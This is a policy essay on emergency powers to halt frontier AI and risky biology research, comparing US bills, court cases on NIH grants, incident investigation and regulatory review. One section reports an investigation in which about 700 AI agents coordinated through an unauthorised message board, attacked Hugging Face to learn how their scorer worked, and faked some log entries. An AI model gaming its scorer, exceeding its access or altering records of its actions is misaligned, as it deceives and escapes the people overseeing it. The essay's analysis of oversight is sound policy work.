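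The draft is also narrower than the framework it came from. In June, Anthropic named four catastrophic risks, but only three of them are grounds for blocking a model under the draft. The exception is the risk that Quartz (2026) describes as AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws.

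The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part, on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent.

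This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. A court could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

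Trahan argued for the bill by saying, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive. The bill combines the speed of the June action with written reasons, deadlines and a way for developers to have an order lifted. They could apply at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. The order would also expire on its own, unlike an FDA clinical hold.

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. But it would not have justified an emergency order unless officials could link it to a possible catastrophe. The bill also gives one politician great power for up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The hearing is a weaker check than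 it looks, because the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that similar wording made an earlier version of the bill harmful overall, though it was otherwise the best federal proposal so far. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the government could act on those grounds.

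### Licences and bans

Licensing puts the burden of proof on developers, who must satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency with this power to a Senate committee in May 2023. The best argument for licensing is that developers hold most of the evidence, so the regulator should refuse a licence when that evidence is missing. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The main objection is that a regulator with too few experts would delay many harmless models, and large companies could withstand the delay better than small ones.

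The nearest current proposal is a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of $1 million a day. This is weaker than a licence because developers would have to take part in the evaluation but not pass it.

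The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Developers who ignored it could face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot. Its supporters' strongest argument is that nobody may be able to stop such a system once its danger is obvious, so waiting for evidence would be a mistake.

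Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Under a ban, the dispute would be about whether a system fits the definition rather than whether it is dangerous. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system fits, which could be very difficult because AI companies already disagree about much narrower thresholds.

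Other bills are at an earlier stage. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill, which Cruz linked to biological and nuclear threats.

### Ten days before release

Suppose an evaluator concludes on 1 March that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer plans to release the model on 11 March and believes its filters will block requests for such help. Under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, so the warning could arrive as late as 4 March.

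| Proposal | Who must prove what | Position on 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must show a judge a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead unless the judge has blocked it |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary must make a preliminary determination, then defend it at a hearing if the developer asks for one | Release stops if the Secretary has issued an order |
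| Risk Evaluation Act | The developer must take part in the federal programme | Release is legal if the developer has complied |
| Licence before release | The developer must satisfy the regulator that the model is safe enough | Release waits for the regulator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The government must show that the system fits a banned category | The biological finding matters only if it helps to show this |

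Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have seven days to check the evaluator's work, write a petition and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but usually only if the evidence is already strong.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the release on 4 March. If the developer requested a hearing on the last possible day, 14 March, the decision would be due by 13 April. The provisional order would expire on 18 April. A final order issued that day would last until 17 July, so the government could stop the release for 135 days before it needed new findings.

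The European Commission would struggle to act before 11 March under its ordinary procedure, because the ten working days required amount to two weeks. It would have to treat the case as urgent or wait until the model was on sale. Someone would also have to tell the Commission about the finding, since a duty to report it to the Commerce Department would not ensure that the Commission learned of it.

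In all these systems, the evidence would be weak after a few days, since even Anthropic's large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The developer would cite its filters. The FRONTIER Act also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so the government would have to show that the model adds something new.

The outcome may therefore depend on what the government has to prove. In most American civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If a judge applied that standard to the catastrophe itself, the government would have to show that its probability was above 50%. But suppose a mistaken 45-day halt would cost $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $50 billion. By the earlier rule, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, assuming the halt would prevent it.

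A good law would require the government to prove that a serious risk exists, not that the disaster will probably happen. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A release planned for next week would plausibly make the risk impending even if an attack were years away. The draft's requirement of a foreseeable and imminent risk could lead to the same result, but a cautious judge might read "imminent" as describing the attack rather than the risk.

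### Where an order stops working

Two Italian orders show that a regulator has less control over an AI model once its weights are public. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. OpenAI restored service on 28 April, after improving its privacy information and age checks. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek. It could restrict the company's own service, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and anyone who had downloaded them could continue to run it.

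A recall of open weights has little practical effect, because the developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but private copies remain. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It probably would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the model. Since a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot take back published weights, regulators should accept weaker evidence for delaying the publication of weights than for delaying a release hosted on the company's servers.

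A company would struggle to move a training run abroad, because large data centres take years to build, but it could send a finished model's weights across a border in hours. The FRONTIER Act would cover affiliates, so a company could not evade it simply by handing the work to a foreign subsidiary. It would do little about an unconnected foreign developer with no American business. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but the developer can continue training it and selling it elsewhere.

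Internal use is the easiest to hide. The FRONTIER Act would let licensed evaluators inspect a developer's records at any time, but only if the developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Even the tier below requires revenue above $50 million. A company that sold nothing and kept a powerful model to itself could spend billions and remain outside both tiers. The Secretary could still order it to stop, and it would have to report incidents, but it would have no outside evaluator to report problems. Dropping the revenue test for companies that spend heavily would close this gap.

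### Handing the lead to a competitor

Developers and some politicians worry that stopping one company only lets another overtake it. Models' time horizons currently double about every 110 days. At that rate, a 45-day halt to all of a company's development would be a nuisance, leaving its models' time horizons about 1.3 times shorter than they would otherwise have been. A 135-day halt would leave them about 2.3 times shorter, and the company could lose its lead.

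Halting only a model's release would disrupt much less than halting the whole project, because researchers could keep working and fix the safeguards, although the company would lose sales. The FRONTIER Act allows such partial orders, including orders limited to certain users or purposes. Officials should normally start by halting release, but that would not be enough if the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, as with an agent that escapes its controls.

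Competition also affects how much harm a halt prevents. If an American competitor is about to release a model with the same capability, the Secretary can stop that one too, and should send evaluators to check it as soon as the first finding arrives. A foreign competitor is a more serious problem. If it would release a similar model 90 days later, halting the American model would prevent only part of the harm, though the delay could still be long enough to warn DNA suppliers and improve their screening.

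The argument against a halt is weakest when nobody has checked whether a competitor is close. A developer facing a halt has an incentive to claim that one is close, so the government should ask for evidence of that too.

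## Holding fast decisions to account

An official who can stop a dangerous experiment overnight can also stop a harmless one by mistake, or a useful one because a minister dislikes its findings. The usual protections are notice, a hearing and an appeal, but these take weeks or months, and a dangerous experiment may be finished by then.

Much of this conflict goes away if the official acts first and has to justify the decision soon afterwards. American courts have long accepted this order. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it believed to be rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages later.

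Federal judges use the same approach when they issue a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order must describe that harm and explain why the judge did not wait. It lasts at most 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. Whoever asked for the order must normally put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, which is unfortunate because it is the party most likely to want a laboratory closed.

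### What a quick review needs

The delays in the table are rough estimates for a well-run office.

| Safeguard | Delay before the stop | Protection after it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A few hours, or none if they can follow the next day | Moderate: the researcher knows what to contest |
| Automatic expiry | None | Strong against neglect, weak if officials can renew the order without new evidence |
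| Prompt hearing | None if held afterwards; one to several weeks if held first | Strong if the hearing can end or narrow the order |
| Independent reviewer | None if the review comes afterwards; hours to weeks if the reviewer must approve first | Strong if the reviewer can overrule the official |
| Published statistics | None | None for the person stopped, but outsiders can see patterns of misuse |
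| Compensation or restored funding | None | Partial: money cannot replace a lost cell line or a missed year |

Nearly all the delay comes from holding the hearing or independent review before the decision. Holding it in the two weeks after the decision saves two weeks if the official was right, but the researcher loses two weeks of work if the official was wrong.

One page of written reasons is enough if it names the evidence, the harm the official fears and the part of the work that must stop. Written reasons matter mainly because they record what the official thought at the time. Without that record, an official challenged months later can give better reasons than the ones that led to the decision.

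If a halt expires automatically, it ends when officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would expire this way, but the 2025 suspensions of pathogen research did not. With automatic expiry, an overloaded office could miss a deadline and let a dangerous project restart. A sensible precaution would be to send any order about to expire to a duty judge, who could extend it for a few days.

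The reviewer must have the power to lift the order and should not owe their job to the person who issued it. A right of reply gives weaker protection. For example, a company whose drug trial is on clinical hold gets an answer within 30 days, but the answer comes from the agency that stopped the trial.

Published figures should include how many orders the office issued, how long people waited for a hearing, and how many orders the reviewers lifted. Readers could easily misinterpret the last figure, because a cautious office should expect a high share of its orders to be lifted. In the earlier example of 59 flagged projects, only about nine were dangerous, and an accurate second check would clear roughly four in five. If reviewers never lift an order, they are probably approving whatever the office sends them.

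Compensation for a short halt can be cheap. If each of those 59 projects costs $500,000 a year, compensating all of them for a two-week halt would cost about $1.1 million. Researchers who keep their salaries also have less reason to hide a problem. The money should come from a central fund, because an agency that paid for every false alarm from its own budget might stop raising alarms.

Steps that nobody can undo, such as destroying a virus collection or deleting a model, should need approval in advance because a review afterwards would come too late. Officials can usually lock the material away in the meantime. OpenAI did something similar when it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

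### Making rules without asking first

Sometimes an agency needs to stop a whole class of experiments, which requires a rule rather than an order to one laboratory. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. This often takes a year or more. The agency can skip these steps for "good cause", when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it must publish its reasons with the rule.

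Courts interpret the exception narrowly. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule, without first taking public comment, that let an engine maker pay penalties and go on selling engines that did not meet a pollution standard. A federal appeals court struck it down less than five months later, because the only emergency was one company's financial trouble. The same court had been more lenient in 2004, when it upheld security rules under which pilots who posed a threat could lose their licences.

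Judges also consider whether the agency wasted time. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health workers, although officials had spent two months writing it. An agency that had spent 441 days on a policy would struggle to argue that it had no time for a 60-day comment period.

Agencies that use this exception often promise to take comments after an emergency rule is in force, but nobody makes them reply. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined a sample of major rules from 2003 to 2010 that agencies had issued without a draft. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules and never responded on 26 of them, about a third.

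The exception also matters little for the government's strongest control over biology, the conditions it puts on grants, because the 1946 act exempts such rules from public comment. The health department had voluntarily taken comments on them since 1971, but it ended that practice in early 2025. A new condition on NIH grants therefore no longer requires public comment, even when there is no emergency.

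### The cancelled NIH grants

Critics of powers to stop research quickly fear that governments will use them for other purposes. The NIH grant cancellations of 2025 are a good test of this fear, though they had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. Between March and June, NIH cancelled over 2,500 grants, cutting off at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. Many of the grants concerned diversity, gender identity or other subjects that the new administration did not want to support. NIH cancelled them through its control of grants, the same power it used to suspend pathogen research that year.

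Sixteen states sued, as did a group that included the American Public Health Association and individual researchers. On 16 June 2025 Judge William Young ruled the grant terminations "void and illegal" and ordered NIH to restore some of the funding. Waldman (2025) reports in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that Young called the government's directives "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without proper reasoning, and also found them discriminatory. He accepted that a new administration may make "even unpopular or unwise changes", according to SCOTUSblog.

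The government's best argument was that if it had to keep paying while it appealed, it might never get the money back even if it won. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* reports that the government put the sum at $783 million and that the challengers called this figure made up. The researchers' losses were also hard to reverse, because a clinical trial that loses its staff and participants cannot simply resume two years later.

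The Supreme Court sided with the government on the grant money 66 days after Young's ruling, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). It held that Young probably lacked the power to restore the grants, because such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. It did not rule that the terminations were lawful. The decision affected about 800 grants, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *High court OKs pause of $800 million in NIH grants*.

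Four justices thought Young could hear the whole case, and four thought he could hear none of it. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* explains that Justice Amy Coney Barrett decided the outcome with a view none of the other eight shared. In her view, Young could strike down NIH's internal guidance but could not restore the grants NIH had cancelled because of it. The guidance stayed struck down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025). A researcher could therefore prove the policy unlawful, yet remain unpaid and have to bring a new case in a second court.

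Later cases have not settled the matter. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but said that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Other judges seem more willing to help grant recipients. Appeal judges seemed inclined to let Harvard pursue more than $2 billion in an ordinary federal court (Law360, *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*). A Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration could not end existing grants solely because the president's priorities had changed, and criticised it for deliberately slowing the case (Law360, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*).

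Researchers filed a new class action on 16 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026) alleges that NIH cancelled more than 4,000 projects, many of them after keyword searches, and now screens grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms, including "equity" and "climate change". The lead plaintiff, Stanford surgeon Arghavan Salles, was more than halfway through a five-year grant for work on sexual harassment in biomedical research when she lost it. NIH may dispute these claims. The plaintiffs concede that the government may set funding priorities, but argue that it may not use its money to silence particular viewpoints.

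The fear of misuse is well founded in the sense that NIH quickly stopped thousands of projects and a judge found that it had acted unlawfully. But NIH did this without any special power over dangerous research, so refusing to create such a power would not have saved any of the grants. The danger is that a safety order would be harder to challenge, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who say that lives are at risk. A law on dangerous research should therefore require each order to name a specific physical hazard. It should also give one court the power to both review the order and restore the money, since researchers who won in the wrong court in 2025 gained little from it.

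### Investigators who need permission

Reviewers also need to know what happened, and in AI the developer usually decides whether outsiders can find out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms.

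They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but the ones METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

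OpenAI was fairly generous with access. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out in its drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR estimates that in total it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week of the attack.

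METR and OpenAI agreed to limit METR's investigation to seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than the week Fortune reported, but almost every transcript came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

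OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew that a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says this affected some decisions in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. It took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

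Unlike air-crash investigators, METR also had to rely on a model involved in the attack to analyse the evidence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied about the evidence but could not rule it out.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, works on very different terms.

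| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Federal law |
| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to supply | The board can issue subpoenas, and operators must preserve wreckage and records |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Whatever the board thinks contributed to the accident |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board decides, within legal limits on material such as cockpit recordings |
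| Time to report | Four weeks | About 30 days for a preliminary report, usually one to two years for the final one |
| Effect | None required | The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations to it within 90 days |

The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, and its conclusions about the cause of an accident are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but only the board's staff write the analysis.

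Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports their view that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Under their proposal, the body could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, would have to limit the investigation to that incident, and would protect some confidential information. These limits resolve most of developers' reasonable objections.

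An AI equivalent of the NTSB would need to report faster. At the current rate, AI time horizons double about five times in eighteen months, so a final report that took that long would describe models that nobody still used. The preliminary report would be more useful to copy, since it takes 30 days, which is about what METR needed. Legal independence would also give only partial protection. The law gives NTSB members five-year terms and allows no more than three of the five to come from one party, but President Trump removed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 before his term ended.

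Congress has taken early steps. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned subcommittee investigation and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). A Senate committee can demand documents but is not set up to read a thousand transcripts. In November, members of both parties proposed a standing board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The board's effectiveness will depend much more on whether it can demand evidence than on who chairs it.

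### What to punish and what to help with

Once reviewers know what happened, they have to decide whether anyone deserves punishment. The philosopher Douglas would attach sanctions only to minimum duties that rule-makers can state precisely in advance, such as the ban on inventing data. Every scientist knows what that ban means, and an investigator can establish whether somebody broke it. Scientists should also aim for ideals above this minimum, but they will seldom fully reach them, and nobody should have to answer to a committee for falling short.

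Some minimum duties, such as not making the world worse, are too vague to enforce, so Douglas recommends helping researchers meet them. A university can offer confidential ethics advice or place a philosopher or social scientist in the laboratory to raise awkward questions early. A funder can suggest changes to a proposal before the work starts. Douglas insists that these advisers must not become enforcers, because enforcing such vague duties would risk politicising science.

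The US pathogen policy of July 2026 only partly passes this test. Its bans on creating a mirror organism and recreating an extinct virus are precise, and lying on the required declaration is a clear offence. But the policy's second condition, on harm to society, is almost as vague as Douglas's example, and a researcher who misjudges it can lose funding for up to five years. On Douglas's argument, the government should punish researchers for lying but advise them on how to judge harm to society.

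But the NIH grants show that a minimum duty needs a plausible connection to some harm as well as precision. A list of 235 forbidden words would be about as precise as a rule can be. If the complaint is accurate, Salles had to describe a career of research on gender equity without the words "gender" and "equity". Douglas could answer that the plaintiffs say NIH never published the list, so researchers did not have the clear warning that a fair minimum duty requires. That is true, but publishing the list would hardly have made it a good rule.

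Unforeseen dangers are a harder problem for Douglas, because no precise rule exists for them. Advice will not stop a researcher who disagrees with it. The solution is to separate stopping research from punishing researchers. An official should be able to impose a short, paid halt on fairly vague grounds, because a halt does not accuse anyone of misconduct. Penalties would apply only to clear breaches, such as ignoring the halt, destroying records or lying to the reviewer. This works only if the halt is short and paid, because losing a year's funding is a punishment even if it is officially called a halt.

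### Who should sit on the review body

Specialists are necessary, but they share blind spots. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Sam Weiss Evans, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022) describes a case in which a conference asked researchers at an American drug company how someone could misuse their software. The software predicted which molecules were toxic so that the company could avoid them. When the researchers reversed that goal, the software produced 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, yet they admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

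Evans would add social scientists, practitioners from outside universities and, where relevant, security experts to the panels that review research. He would also include people from groups that have gained little from past research and often bear its burdens. The Joint Genome Institute, a US government laboratory, already has experts in law, ethics and security review proposals alongside scientists.

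A panel this broad could not meet at short notice, so two or three people on call should make the first decision, including one who knows the field and has no stake in the project. The full panel would then review the decision within a couple of weeks. In AI it will be hard to find people without a stake, because most experts work for a developer, used to, or hope to. A developer's employees should not vote on whether to stop a rival's model.

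Members of the public belong on the full panel. Specialists can estimate the chance that a virus escapes, but they have no special authority on how much risk a town should accept in return for a possible vaccine. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 learned enough of the science in a few months to write workable rules. Some evidence is secret, however, and a single layperson among ten professors will probably defer to them. It would help to have at least three public members and to give them pay, training, security clearance and full votes. Choosing them by lot, like jurors, would make it harder for an agency to pick people who agree with it.

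Some seats on the panel should also go to people who would be harmed if it is too cautious. For the suspended tuberculosis projects, that would have meant someone who has had tuberculosis.

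## Keeping the rules up to date

A panel that reviews individual halts will soon notice when a rule keeps stopping harmless work or letting dangerous work through. It can lift an order, but it usually can't rewrite the rule, which takes a separate process. In AI, the facts behind a rule can change within a year of its adoption. Adaptive regulation plans for revision from the start, through scheduled reviews, expiry dates or standards that an agency can change by itself.

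### Acting before the evidence is in

Rule-makers in a new field face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Xavier explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) that acting early may entrench a badly aimed rule, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that rules, as well as technologies, become harder to change over time, because companies organise their compliance around the first version and officials who defended it are reluctant to admit a mistake.

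California follows an approach that the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues calls "trust but verify". SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own safety practices, but it requires large developers to publish theirs and all frontier developers to report certain incidents. Singer and colleagues explain that the state trusts the companies to manage the risks because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. Starting with disclosure rules is sensible because they do much less damage than bans when they are badly designed.

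So far California has trusted companies more than it has checked them. SB 53 requires no audits, and its definition of an incident excluded the Hugging Face break-in, which provided some of the year's most useful evidence. The state also competes with the companies for people who could do the checking. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and contributed to the later one by Singer and colleagues, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the later report, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, who helped write that report, has joined Cal OES, the state office that receives incident reports.

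### Learning and then changing

New evidence improves a rule only if somebody has to act on it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

The researchers collected 32 American initiatives for revising old rules and found only five that qualified. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened, or because it had not changed anything of substance. Six of those they dropped were promises of regular reviews that nobody seemed to have carried out. Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without learning anything new, while others learned something but did not change their rules. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects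 of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result. The survey was informal, so five in 32 is not a success rate for regulation in general, but the results do suggest that promising to review a rule achieves little by itself.

The five programmes cover air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first regulated all airborne particles together. When studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, it changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress gave the agency extra money for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. If everyone expects a rule to be permanent, funders have little reason to pay for research that might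 show it to be wrong.

In all five cases, one body assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, such as Congress, had to impose these arrangements. Agencies have legitimate reasons to resist them. A rule that may soon disappear is harder to enforce, reversals make an agency look weak, and reviews take staff away from writing new rules. Regulated companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing.

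### How often to look again

In *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) compare one-off reviews with scheduled and continuous ones. A one-off review suits a rule whose subject has changed once and then settled. They recommend repeated reviews where change continues, and found that these work best when staff follow the evidence continuously. For example, the EPA used to start each five-yearly review of its air standards almost from scratch. It then reorganised its staff to track the science between reviews, which made the deadline easier to meet.

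When rules are revised often, laboratories and companies can't plan around them, and some may put off complying in the hope that the next review will relax them. But a planned review can help opposing sides agree on a first version, since each side knows it will get another chance to change it.

Laws that set an interval rarely give a reason for it. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent when the subject changes quickly and less frequent when each review is expensive. A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose each review costs *K*, and the yearly harm from an outdated rule grows by *m* for every year since its last revision. With reviews every *T* years, the average yearly cost is *K*/*T* + *mT*/2, which is lowest when:

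***T* = √(2*K*/*m*)**

If a review costs $2 million and the yearly harm grows by $1 million a year, the best interval between reviews is two years. If the harm grows 16 times as fast, the best interval is six months. Because the interval varies inversely with the square root of the growth rate, a fourfold error in estimating that rate only doubles or halves the interval.

This approach is harder to apply to AI because the technology's capabilities multiply. At the current rate, models' time horizons grow about tenfold between yearly reviews. Over five years, the interval in many American statutes, they would grow about 100,000-fold if the trend lasted that long. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months, which is much more realistic, although nobody has tested that framework in practice. Most of these reviews could be short and end with no change. Rules for biology can usually go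 longer between reviews, and the US pathogen policy of July 2026 sets a four-year review. That seems reasonable for ordinary laboratory methods, but slow for software that designs new biological agents.

### The tools and their weak points

| Tool | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Staff, data and a fixed interval in law | Officials skip the review or treat it as paperwork |
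| Review after an event | Incident reports, investigators and a stated trigger | Nobody reports the event, or only a disaster is enough |
| Expiry clause | Somebody with the time and authority to renew the rule | A useful rule lapses, or lobbyists reopen it at every renewal |
| Standards delegated to an agency | Legal authority and technical experts | The experts finish late, or industry dominates the drafting |
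| Supervised trial | Volunteers, a comparison and an end date | Participants lobby to keep the trial going whatever it finds |

The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), a summary by Bennear and Wiener, counts at least 40 US statutes that call for repeated reviews of regulations. About half give an interval in years, and the rest use words such as "periodically". Agencies are more likely to carry out reviews with a fixed interval, but these can still be late. The EPA must review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years. It issued its standard for pulp and paper mills in 1998 and published the revised version 14 years later, in September 2012.

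A 1980 law requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect small businesses. In 2021 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, was still working through a backlog of first reviews. Anyone affected can ask a court to enforce this duty, but almost nobody has, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?*.

The reviews that do happen have mixed results. Every agency Bennear and Wiener interviewed said reviews had at least sometimes led to real improvements, mostly where the science or technology was changing. But the agencies were judging their own work, and some staff described the ten-year reviews as box-ticking. OSHA's reviews had mainly changed its guidance and enforcement rather than its rules. No agency could give an example of a review that compared how well different rules worked.

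Regulators can avoid choosing a review interval by reviewing a rule after an event, such as an accident or repeated requests for the same exemption. The Federal Aviation Administration watches for such requests. If many drone operators ask for the same exemption, the agency treats this as a sign that the rule is out of date. Other regulators could easily copy this inexpensive method. The exemptions from the 2014 funding pause on virus research were a useful signal of this kind.

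Expiry clauses put more pressure on officials. In January 2021, the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the department objected under the next administration that the reviews would cost too much and divert staff from other work. The department withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect. An overstretched agency could have lost useful protections by missing deadlines. Expiry therefore suits emergency halts much better than basic safety rules, because the default after a halt should be a return to normal work.

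Delegating standards to an agency is often the quickest way to keep rules current. NIH could revise its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA without Congress, because they were conditions on its own grants. It relaxed them in December 1978 and several times in the early 1980s, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments posed little danger. A rule that refers to an outside standard can still become outdated when that standard is revised, because American regulations normally adopt one particular edition of it. *Periodic Retrospective Review*, by ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies arrange for standards organisations to tell them about relevant revisions.

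In a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few participants work under new or relaxed rules while it watches the results. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* warns that many policy experiments cannot produce a decisive result and that they create interest groups that resist ending them. Regulators can reduce these problems by stating in advance which result would end the trial and appointing someone outside it to measure that result. They should also limit the trial's size and raise the limit only as evidence comes in, since early enthusiasm can grow quickly even when the data are weak.

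### California's first revision

California has had to revise its frontier AI law almost immediately.

| Date | Event | Days since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 | 0 |
| 1 January 2026 | The law takes effect | 94 |
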